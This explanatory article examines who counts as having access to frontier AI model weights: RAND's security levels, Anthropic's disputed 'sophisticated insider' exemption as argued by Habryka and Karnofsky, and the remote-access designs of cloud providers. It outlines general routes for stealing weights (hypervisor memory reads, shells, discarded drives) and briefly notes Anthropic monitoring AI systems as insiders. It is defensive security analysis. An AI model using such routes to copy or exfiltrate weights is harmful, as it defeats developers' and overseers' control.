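# Should cloud, data-center and hardware-vendor staff count among the people who can access frontier model weights?

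## What a weight-access count measures, and who works on the machines that hold the weights

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model does its job well. Once trained, they hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored as a set of files, which total terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without the developer.

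A thief who takes the weights skips the computing, the data and most of the research that went into them. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout the weights fit into), which might be inferred from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer cannot monitor use or suspend an account when the model runs on the thief's own machines, and cannot take a leaked copy back. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI companies from hostile states, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can also strip out the safety training. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

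The people with access to weights are also easier to count than those with access to other secrets, because weights are files in particular places. Research know-how is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of it can get out in a brief conversation. A weight-access count is a stated number of people who can access a developer's model weights, under some definition of access.

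### The advice to keep the number small

RAND based its recommendations on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It grouped the recommendations into five security levels, according to the attacker a developer wants to stop. SL1 is enough to stop amateurs, and SL2 is enough to stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought no developer could yet withstand those top-priority operations.

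RAND's scheme covers insiders only from SL3 up, where RAND calls it critical to reduce the number of people with authorized access. Any of these people might steal the weights, and an outsider can bribe, threaten or impersonate them, so having fewer of them also helps against outside attackers. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported researchers' calls for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access.

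For SL3, RAND recommends that at most 100 people have throttled access, which lets them run any code they like on the weights but take data out only slowly. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. RAND arrived at these limits through rounds of consultation with experts, who did not agree on them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

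### Who works on the machines

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Equipment on that scale needs constant maintenance, and most of the people who do this work are not employed by the AI developer.

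Site reliability engineers keep a provider's systems running. They watch for failures, roll out software updates, move work away from faulty machines and log in remotely to find out why something broke. The job can require very powerful permissions, at least for short periods. AI developers also employ such engineers, and RAND wants these engineers trained in how a configuration error can expose weights. The doubt is only about whether to count the engineers who work for the cloud provider.

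Data-center technicians install servers, run cables, swap failed drives and circuit boards, and remove old equipment. A technician with no login on a machine may still be able to carry part of it out of the room. RAND makes the same point about maintenance, cleaning and support staff who can enter the room, even if their jobs have nothing to do with the sensitive system.

Most staff of chip and firmware vendors work away from the machines that hold the weights, though some engineers help set up equipment on site or examine parts that customers send back. The vendor's engineers normally write the firmware, which is the low-level software inside a chip or device, sign it cryptographically and issue the updates. Some firmware runs on the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server board that can control the server remotely, even when the server is off. RAND's SL3 benchmark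 calls for installing critical security updates, including firmware updates, on production systems within seven days, so a developer that follows this security advice also installs vendors' code promptly and often.

### The path of one copy

Before a developer runs a finished model on a rented server, the model is a group of checkpoint files, the saved output of training, in the developer's main storage. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends keeping these files only on servers and encrypting them, with the keys in a separate management system. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. The developer's employees decide who may read the files. If the storage is a rented service, the cloud provider's reliability engineers run it and its technicians maintain the drives.

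The files then cross a network, normally encrypted, and are often saved to a drive inside the rented server. Apart from visitors and vendors' engineers, the people in this building work for the cloud provider, the company that operates the site, or their contractors. Some serving systems save time by sharing the work of loading a model among several machines, but each server still receives and holds its own copy, according to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026).

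When the model starts up, a program loads the weights from the files into the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the model's arithmetic. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) traces this step in vLLM, a program for running language models, which first builds the model's empty structure and then fills in the weights from the checkpoint files. The time needed to fill in the weights grows in direct proportion to the size of the files. A small model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 3.6 gigabytes.

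When weights are loaded onto an accelerator, they usually pass through host memory, the server's ordinary working memory, and an operator can keep them there to make the next start faster. Loading happens repeatedly, and *InstantInfer* (2026) lists the occasions: the developer updates the weights, the operator starts more instances to meet a jump in demand, or a crash forces a restart. Crashes matter for the count because when a server keeps failing, a reliability engineer works on it from the console and then a technician works on it at the rack. An accelerator can calculate only with decrypted weights, so an ordinary server has a readable copy in memory throughout this work. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt data in use, is meant to keep that copy from the machine's operator.

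The last stage begins when hardware fails or gets old, and a technician employed by the provider or a contractor removes the drive or the board. Memory chips lose their contents without power, but not immediately, and RAND mentions attackers who freeze them to read what remains. A drive keeps what the server wrote to it. RAND describes storage devices thrown away without being wiped or shredded as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker, and notes that several companies failed to destroy the data on discarded drives. A disposal firm may then handle the drive, and the manufacturer's repair staff may handle the board, even though their employers may have no contract with the AI developer.

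### Authorized access and effective access

Authorized access is access the developer has granted to a named person. Effective access is the practical ability to get a usable copy of the weights, with or without permission.

Suppose a developer has authorized 40 of its employees. Five can copy the weight files, and the other 35 work through a throttled interface that lets out very little data. The model runs on a rented server, where two of the provider's engineers can log in as administrators and read the memory. Ten technicians can remove the drives, but the drives hold only encrypted data and the technicians have no keys. The authorized count is therefore 40, but the effective count, if each person acts alone, is seven, made up of the five employees and the provider's two engineers. If somebody forgets to encrypt the drives, the effective count rises to 17 while the authorized count stays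 at 40.

So effective access can add outsiders to the authorized list, but good controls can also take people off it, including the developer's own researchers. RAND suggests that throttled access might let an approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. Fifty people, the number of accounts RAND gives as an example of a hard limit, would need 20 months if they pooled their allowances. RAND also warns that a thief might copy only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs well. For a model that stores each weight in 16 bits, that would cut the 20 months to five. Whether a throttled researcher has effective access therefore depends on how many colleagues might conspire and how soon the developer would notice.

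Effective access is also much harder to establish than authorized access, which a developer can look up in its own permission system. To find out who could copy the weights in practice, the developer has to know how the provider's administrative tools work, who has keys to the server room, and what happened to failed drives.

RAND does not settle which of the two a count should measure. Its limits of 100, 50 and 20 apply to permissions that a developer grants. The SL3 benchmark rules out access to the weights for any third-party service, yet it allows a developer to store them with a cloud provider, on a network reserved for sensitive data. Those provisions are consistent only if storing weights on a provider's machines does not count as giving the provider access. Elsewhere in the benchmark, RAND addresses suppliers whose employees "could access" sensitive material, which is much closer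 to effective access. For them it asks for security commensurate with the developer's own but sets no limit on their number.

### Three hosting arrangements

The number of outsiders who might count depends on where the model runs. Three arrangements cover most cases, although many customers also rent virtual machines, where the provider's software sits between the customer and the hardware.

| Arrangement | Who employs the technicians | Who runs the software that loads the weights |
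|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data center | The developer, its parent company or a contractor | The developer or its parent company |
| Rented bare metal | The cloud provider, site operator or a contractor | The developer |
| Provider's managed service | The cloud provider, site operator or a contractor | The cloud provider |

A developer that owns its data center has the most control over who enters it, though it still depends on chip and firmware vendors. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are close to this case, since Epoch AI describes them as using capacity from their parent companies. Ownership can make the count look odd, however, because Google also rents capacity to Anthropic. A Google technician who replaces drives in a hall that serves both companies is an employee of the developer for Gemini's weights and an outsider for Claude's, even though the work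 and the opportunity for access are the same.

A bare-metal server is a rented machine on which the customer runs its own software without the provider's virtualization layer. This removes one way the provider's engineers could look into the customer's work. The provider still owns the board and its management controller, runs the surrounding network and controls physical access. RAND doubted that any standard cloud service could meet its SL4 requirements for isolating weights, but thought a more "boutique" service might.

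In a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, the provider runs the model and sells access to it. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, deploys each outside developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. A post on AWS's community site adds that the account belongs to the Bedrock service team. This separation protects customers' data from the model's developer. It also means that the developer's employees cannot reach this copy of the weights through that account, which Amazon employees operate. A count of only the developer's staff with access could therefore be zero for this copy.

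Such copies are a sizeable part of the business. Epoch AI estimates that Claude models on other companies' platforms took up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing, and that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have used up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI acknowledged the arrangement as early as October 2023, in a statement that VentureBeat quoted in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It wrote that it did not distribute unreleased weights "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", but did not specify there how many of Microsoft's very large staff could reach the files.

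A count of people with weight access is hard to interpret unless the developer explains whom and what it covers. If a developer announces that 40 people can access its weights, the figure might include only employees who have been granted permission, or it might also include the cloud provider's administrators. It might leave out every copy that a cloud company runs on the developer's behalf. Even a published definition can leave room for interpretation. Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" covers an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, but it is still unclear whether a technician at a rented site counts as an insider.

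## What developers publish about access, and the dispute over who is an "insider"

Anthropic has published several accounts of how it protects Claude's weights, which describe the controls in some detail but do not state how many people can access the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, reports that 5.2% of Anthropic's employees work in security and related jobs, but its account of weight security gives no figure for employees who can access the weights. The weight-security appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives none either. OpenAI also gave no number in its 2023 statement about sharing unreleased weights with Microsoft. Anthropic's practice does not show whether OpenAI has given a figure since, or whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI ever has.

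Insiders are hard to count partly because access at Anthropic is temporary. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Suppose 300 employees may request access, 60 did so in the past month, and four have permission at a given moment. Anthropic could truthfully report any of those numbers. Requiring approval for each request reduces the number of people with access at any moment, but it may not reduce the number who can request it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists a plan from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and to give researchers tools that work without direct access.

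All these figures would cover employees only. An Amazon technician presumably does not file a request in Anthropic's system before replacing a failed board.

### What Anthropic requires of its cloud partners

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to get or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections cover misuse by customers and, under the ASL-3 Security Standard, theft of the weights.

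Anthropic has criteria for third-party environments that cover both misuse and theft. On misuse, it commits to documenting how its models will meet the criteria even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". On theft, it wrote in 2025 that partners must implement security controls equivalent to its own. It listed multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based permissions, integrity checks, logical separation, insider threat protections, audit logs, penetration tests and approval of access to deployed models.

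A provider that met all these requirements would go some way towards keeping its own engineers out of the weights. The list does not specify who at the provider gives the approvals or how many people can request them. Anthropic also did not describe there how it checks that Amazon or Google meets the requirements.

The report gives even less space to physical access to servers. Anthropic considered six routes by which a thief might reach the weights, and its examples of the physical route were office break-ins, stolen devices, surveillance implants and coerced employees. It listed cloud providers under supply-chain attacks, as companies that a third party might break into. The physical controls it described mostly cover offices, guests and the secure destruction of storage media. In 2025 Claude ran in data centers that belonged to other companies, which may be why Anthropic had little to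 report about those sites.

### The change of May 14, 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Its security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programs that single out Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

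A footnote to "internal employees" distinguishes basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

"Sophisticated" is an odd word here because the definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer with a standing login to the right cluster counts as a sophisticated insider, however careless they are, and a gifted hacker in Anthropic's finance department counts as a basic one.

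Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic described the revision as minor. About a week later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew what share of the staff could get access to a system that processes weights. The change may well have been minor if only a few dozen people can, but if most of the research staff can, Anthropic dropped its promise for a large part of the company.

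The change also made the definition of "insider" more important. The standard no longer covers the people whom a weight-access count would include, at least if the count is based on access to systems. Anthropic does not promise protection against anyone in that group. If the group includes cloud companies' staff, it could be many times larger than readers of the policy had assumed.

### Habryka's argument

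In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started from the premise that an AI company's weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. He took the "corporate espionage teams" in Anthropic's policy to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He did not think these companies fell under the policy's exemption for about ten very capable groups. His reasons were that they have no state backing, that they would not need new software flaws to attack machines they own, and that a list long enough to include them would probably run well past ten.

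He then inferred that copies of the weights had to be in a large number of ordinary data centers, because Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions of their clouds and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in those buildings, or entry logs that the provider could not falsify. Even with cameras, Anthropic would have trouble confirming that the machines they showed were the ones running Claude.

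The rest of the argument assumes that a senior executive orders the theft. An espionage team with that backing could alter the entry logs, or send a new copy of Claude to a different machine from the one Anthropic expected. It could then spend as long as it liked with the hardware. Habryka argued that a competent team could extract the weights under those conditions, a claim that depends on the kind of attack on server memory that researchers have tried in laboratories. He also cited an Anthropic paper that set out the measures needed to protect a running model from the machine's operator. Most of those measures were not standard practice in data centers, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers did not fully implement them.

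Habryka wrote as an outsider, without knowledge of the contracts or the machines. It is sound to infer from the cloud regions that the weights are in many buildings, and Anthropic's February 2026 report confirms that Claude runs on all three companies' platforms. But the regions show very little about how well the provider protects any one server. The inference from Anthropic's paper is weaker, because a company might recommend a protection it already has and wants others to adopt.

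An executive would also have to want the weights badly enough to risk stealing them. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft at about 50%. He put the chance that any of them would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He thought such a theft would be as big a scandal as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was enormous but did happen. He complained that the policy promised something that Anthropic was not doing, though he did not find Anthropic's arrangements especially reckless.

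If Amazon's leadership ordered a theft, it would hardly matter whether 20 or 2,000 employees had access, because the people who approve access and read the logs work for the same leadership. The number matters much more when a technician or engineer acts alone or takes a bribe from an outsider. The LessWrong discussion moved between these cases, which explains some of the disagreement.

### The replies from Anthropic

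Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including cloud providers' environments. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May 14 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

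Clinton's two answers are consistent, but in the email Clinton withdrew much of what the public reply seemed to offer. Anthropic can apply ASL-3 to every cloud even though ASL-3 excludes any cloud employees who count as sophisticated insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and later led the rewriting of the policy, also began by saying that the May 14 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He found the scenario puzzling because he did not think cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval. He thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

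Habryka answered that this use of "insider" led to absurd results. If the head of a rival company counted as an insider, Anthropic could send him unencrypted weights with a request not to use them and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky replied that a page he had just found by searching for "insider risk", published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, seemed to support something closer to his own reading. He thought people with authorized access formed a natural category, because it is hard to be secure against any of them and the company has its own reasons to keep the group contained and vetted.

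Karnofsky acknowledged that his view of the danger also influenced his reading. At the current level of AI capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers would contain them. He did not think an Amazon executive with a secret espionage team added much to that risk. He still said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer, or to fit the threat better. He had also come to doubt that a policy should go into this much detail in advance.

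Habryka then returned to the footnote, which refers to access to systems that process weights. He argued that data-center executives plainly have such access, since they can more or less walk up to the machines. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but were not authorized to access the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he was not personally confident of that.

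Karnofsky's answer made the exempt group much smaller, which in one respect strengthened Habryka's case. If most technicians and executives at the cloud companies were not sophisticated insiders, the exemption did not cover them, and Anthropic had promised to be protected against them. Habryka immediately drew that conclusion. He believed that such people could extract the weights, so he thought Anthropic was breaking its policy even on Karnofsky's reading.

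In his last substantive reply, Karnofsky said he thought of the groups in scope as including partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. Habryka called the statement about partners' employees important and clear, but thought it unlikely to be true.

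Over a few comments, Karnofsky went from treating the threat from cloud companies as out of scope to treating Anthropic as protected against most of their staff. His final position is more specific than anything in the footnote. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's actual security, because it is one employee's impression, posted on a forum, of controls he said he had not followed closely.

### The numbers in the exchange

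Habryka reported that the people he had asked expected there to be about 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders. He estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if the term also covered the staff of cloud companies. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and he expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber the outsiders in the group. Habryka later wrote that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, but he acknowledged that it might be only tens because he did not know whom Anthropic had authorized.

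All of these numbers are guesses. Nobody in the discussion produced an access list, a staff roster or a calculation. Habryka had spoken to five to 15 people about what the policy meant, many of them with some background in security, but he did not explain how he arrived at 2,000 to 3,000. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky gave a figure from Anthropic.

The broad guess is 20 to 60 times the narrow one, mostly because they use different definitions, and both could be about right for the group they cover. The broad guess might be too low for everyone who can touch a machine that runs Claude, since Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's Indiana campus alone has about 700,000 chips. It could also be far too high for the people who could obtain a usable copy of the weights. Habryka assumed that physical access usually leads to the weights, while Karnofsky assumed that it usually does not, so they would disagree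 about how many people have effective access even if they agreed on who has physical access.

Karnofsky's answer about outsiders implied that some employees of partner companies have authorized access to Claude's weights. Habryka had assumed that nobody at Google, Amazon or Microsoft was allowed to look at them. If Karnofsky was right, even the narrowest count, which includes only people with permission to access the weights, would have to include some people whom Anthropic does not employ.

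### How each reading fits the texts

The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka on who counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and it would be strange for a note on employees to exempt the staff of other companies. Anthropic also dealt with partners' environments under a separate heading, and it put corporate espionage teams in scope without making an exception for companies that host Claude. Habryka reported that language models, including Google's Gemini, gave the same reading as his, but this adds little because their answers were based on the same few sentences.

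Anthropic's wording does not consistently support this narrow reading, however. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by what the person can access, without mentioning who employs them. The body of its ASL-3 report also replaces the policy's "internal employees" with "basic insiders", which removes the best clue that the term means Anthropic's own employees, although an appendix quotes the policy's wording. The same report requires partners to have "insider threat protections", presumably against the partners' own staff. Under that usage, an Amazon engineer would be an insider at Amazon rather than at Anthropic.

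Karnofsky's later reading, that the exemption covers only people with authorized access to the weights, has less support in the wording. The word "authorized" does not appear in the footnote, and access to a system differs from access to the files on it. However, the definition includes people who "can request" temporary access. This supports his reading, because requests belong to a formal system of permissions, which someone planning to steal a drive would not use.

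CISA defines "insider" more broadly than Habryka, who had thought it meant employees or at most contractors. CISA's definition covers anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, and its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers. It does not specify whose resource a rented server is. A technician at an Amazon site has Amazon's permission to enter the building and handle the machines, so the technician is an Amazon insider. Whether the technician is also an Anthropic insider depends on whether Amazon's server counts as Anthropic's resource while it holds Anthropic's weights.

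The two documents also use "insider" for opposite purposes. CISA wants organizations to know whom to watch, so a broad definition brings more people under observation. Anthropic used the term for people it does not promise to protect against, which means the company has to do less if the definition is broad. Using CISA's broad definition in Anthropic's footnote would defeat much of the point of CISA's definition.

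RAND's report on weight security does not settle who counts as an insider. A commenter on Habryka's post found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" in it, which seems to allow for insiders who are not employees. Another commenter replied that almost all of the report's other passages on insider threats mention only employees. RAND does treat maintenance and cleaning staff as a risk, whether or not it calls them insiders.

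The table shows how each reading applies to four kinds of people. "In scope" means that Anthropic has committed to being highly protected against them.

| Person | The footnote as worded | Karnofsky's final reading | Habryka's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with authorized access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Anthropic employee with access to the systems but no authorization for the weights | Out of scope | In scope | Out of scope |
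| Cloud employee with authorized access to the weights | Unclear | Out of scope | In scope |
| Cloud technician with physical access only | Unclear | In scope | In scope |

Although the footnote is unclear, Karnofsky and Habryka ended up agreeing about the technician. They still disagreed about whether a technician could actually get the weights. That disagreement affects who should be counted, because on Karnofsky's reading a developer can justify leaving technicians off the list only by arguing that its own and its provider's controls will stop them. If those controls are weak, that justification fails, however the policy defines "insider".

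Another commenter in the thread defended the providers by saying that Amazon designs its servers to give its own staff no way to access customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to the hardware had a long history of successful attacks.

### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, three months after Karnofsky had said he would ask for clearer wording. The company dropped the fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, but kept the ASL labels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists the commitments in the new version that still bind Anthropic regardless of what its competitors do. One is to keep at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models past the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

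Anthropic kept the definition through the rewrite, repeating it almost word for word in the weight-security appendix of the February report. Karnofsky had been unable to explain this wording, and the appendix does not specify who counts as an insider. A shorter version elsewhere in the report mentions only insiders with persistent access, which on its own would exclude everyone who has to request access each time. Corporate espionage was still in scope, so the conflict Habryka had described remained.

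Anthropic was more open about its reason for the exclusion. In 2026 it acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against states with entirely new attacks, would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. In its 2025 policy, it had left out the most capable outside attackers on the grounds that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do, a claim it did not make in 2026.

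The appendix lists ten notable controls, and most of them act on people who sign in through Anthropic. A second employee has to approve requests. Only approved software runs on employees' devices, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. A provider's engineer who works through the provider's own administrative tools would presumably face few of these checks. Limits on outgoing data would slow down anyone who copied several terabytes over a network that Anthropic controls, but they would not affect a technician who carried out a drive, and none of the ten controls governs who enters a data center.

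The report gives only one rule about people on a cloud. A version of Claude for national security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and everyone who uses it there must have at least a Secret clearance. The entry does not mention the engineers and technicians who run those clouds.

Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14, 2026, and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to a security blogger's summary of its weight-security appendix, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders and states with new attack chains out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could currently meet a standard that included them. Anthropic listed ten controls, six of them with caveats, but redacted the caveats and did not identify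 the six controls. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern cloud staff.

The August appendix also said the problem is getting harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online across several providers whose security is not equally mature. In 2025 Anthropic had written that partners must implement controls equivalent to its own. Both statements can be true, since two companies can adopt the same controls but apply them with different degrees of care. But the August statement makes it harder to assume that one figure, or one judgment about technicians, fits every provider.

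The same report shows that Anthropic can estimate how many outsiders have a certain kind of access when it looks into the matter. For almost a year, workers at companies that supply human feedback had used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to the blogger's summary, there were roughly 50,000 of these workers, and only the vendors had vetted them. They could talk to the models but had no access to the weights, and the estimate came from an investigation into a mistake.

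The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that ASL-3 was no longer good enough. Anthropic's report had disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than anything the company had released, and he thought its theft would be extremely bad. Karnofsky had defended the exclusions in 2025 partly by arguing that models were not yet capable enough to justify more, a defense that weakens as models improve.

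Data-center staff became a more explicit part of Anthropic's plans in the autumn. On October 19, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had added goals for data-center physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more of its models on bare metal. The goals are part of a wider program of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of those improvements by July 1, 2027.

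Both reasons apply where Anthropic is taking over work that a cloud provider would otherwise do. In its own buildings, Anthropic will employ the technicians, or hire the contractor that does, and can decide who gets a badge. On bare metal, it runs the software that loads the weights, although the provider still owns the hardware and controls physical access to it. The reasons do not apply to managed services such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon operates the account that holds the weights. Anthropic could make good progress on both goals and still learn little more about the people who work on those services.

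The roadmap also sets a goal, due January 1, 2027, of recording all critical AI development inside Anthropic and searching the records for worrying behavior by "insiders (both human and AI)". So Anthropic now counts some of its own models as insiders, but its published definition still does not make clear whether a technician at a rented site is one.

Another October 19 entry describes a prototype of an isolated research environment, with no connection to outside networks. In May, Anthropic had been skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments in the near future. It had spent most of its effort on measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had postponed physical security controls of a matching standard to do other work.

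## What cloud providers' system designs say their engineers can reach

Amazon says its servers give its staff no way to read customers' data, a claim repeated by the commenter who defended the cloud companies on LessWrong. Google and Microsoft make weaker claims. If Amazon's claim is true, the engineers who maintain its servers remotely have no effective access to a model that a developer runs on them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own technical documents, which they write partly to win customers.

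### How a remote engineer could read the weights

The most direct route to the weights is through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. It assigns memory to each virtual machine, so whoever controls it can normally read that memory. AWS says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. An administrator with that access could copy a model's weights while the server runs the model.

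Debugging can require almost as much power. When a service fails in a way nobody expected, an engineer may want a shell on the affected machine, which is a command line that accepts any instruction. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, says someone with a shell could change a running task, steal its credentials, or set up a way to get back in later. Google used to administer its machines through shells and kept them after most staff had stopped needing them, partly for disaster recovery and partly for teaching.

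Access rules tend to be looser in emergencies. Google Cloud (2020) said that during outages its staff could use tools that reach customer data directly, because this was the fastest way to fix the problem. The tools logged each access and the engineer's reason for it.

An engineer might also reach data through the software that decides which programs run on which machines. Google's is called Borg, and the programs it controls include Google Cloud customers' virtual machines. Someone with enough authority over such a system can start a program that already has permission to read the data, without breaking into a server. Google gives this authority through "production roles". Members of a role can read, change or delete the data it owns and can run code in its name. In 2020, the site reliability engineers for a service were generally the people who could deploy programs under its identity.

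At a large provider, these powers usually belong to different teams, so a company could remove its reliability engineers' shell access and still have a hypervisor team that can read memory.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon designs servers without any of these routes. Its Nitro System consists of custom circuit cards, a security chip and a minimal hypervisor. According to AWS, the system underlies every server customers have launched on EC2, its server rental service, since early 2018. It also lets AWS rent out bare-metal servers, which have no hypervisor.

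AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's server, or read customer data on its encrypted drives. Operators with the highest privileges can use only a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS checks the operator's identity and permission each time and logs the command.

Under this arrangement, AWS operators cannot debug some rare faults on the machine where they occur, and must work with the customer to reproduce them on special hardware outside the production fleet. That makes the claim somewhat more believable, since a company with a convenient way in would have less reason to accept this inconvenience.

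The claim also covers accelerators. AWSInsider (2024) quoted AWS as saying it applies to all Nitro-based servers, including those with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU, and to the data customers send to those chips. It covers Anthropic's Trainium servers if Anthropic rents them as ordinary EC2 servers. A campus Amazon built for one customer, such as the one in Indiana, might operate on different terms.

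AWS repeats the claim in section 96 of its standard service terms, updated on May 11, 2026, where it states that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro servers and no technical means of reading or copying it. This gives a customer a stronger basis for a complaint than a marketing page would. But the section covers only encrypted storage volumes, and it doesn't define "AWS personnel", so it is unclear whether a contractor's employee is included. EC2 customers also waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers under the same terms, so a developer on these terms cannot insist on inspecting the machines. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated its own terms.

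### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022, AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC Group's report, assessed seven claims. According to four of them, cloud employees have no way to log in to the host, reach customer content through the administrative commands, read encrypted storage, or read encrypted network traffic. According to the other three, the commands always require authorization, AWS always logs their use, and hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

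The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They found no other way for operators to log in, and the design ruled out emergency procedures for bypassing security. They also considered what a malicious operator could do with the permitted commands. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect, so the damage would resemble a small hardware failure.

NCC Group's review did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, or their firmware and software. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor provides much of the protection that keeps a customer's memory private. The review also excluded physical security and any general assessment of EC2's control services. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes these services as relaying the commands that launch and terminate customers' servers, so they have some of the power that Borg has at Google.

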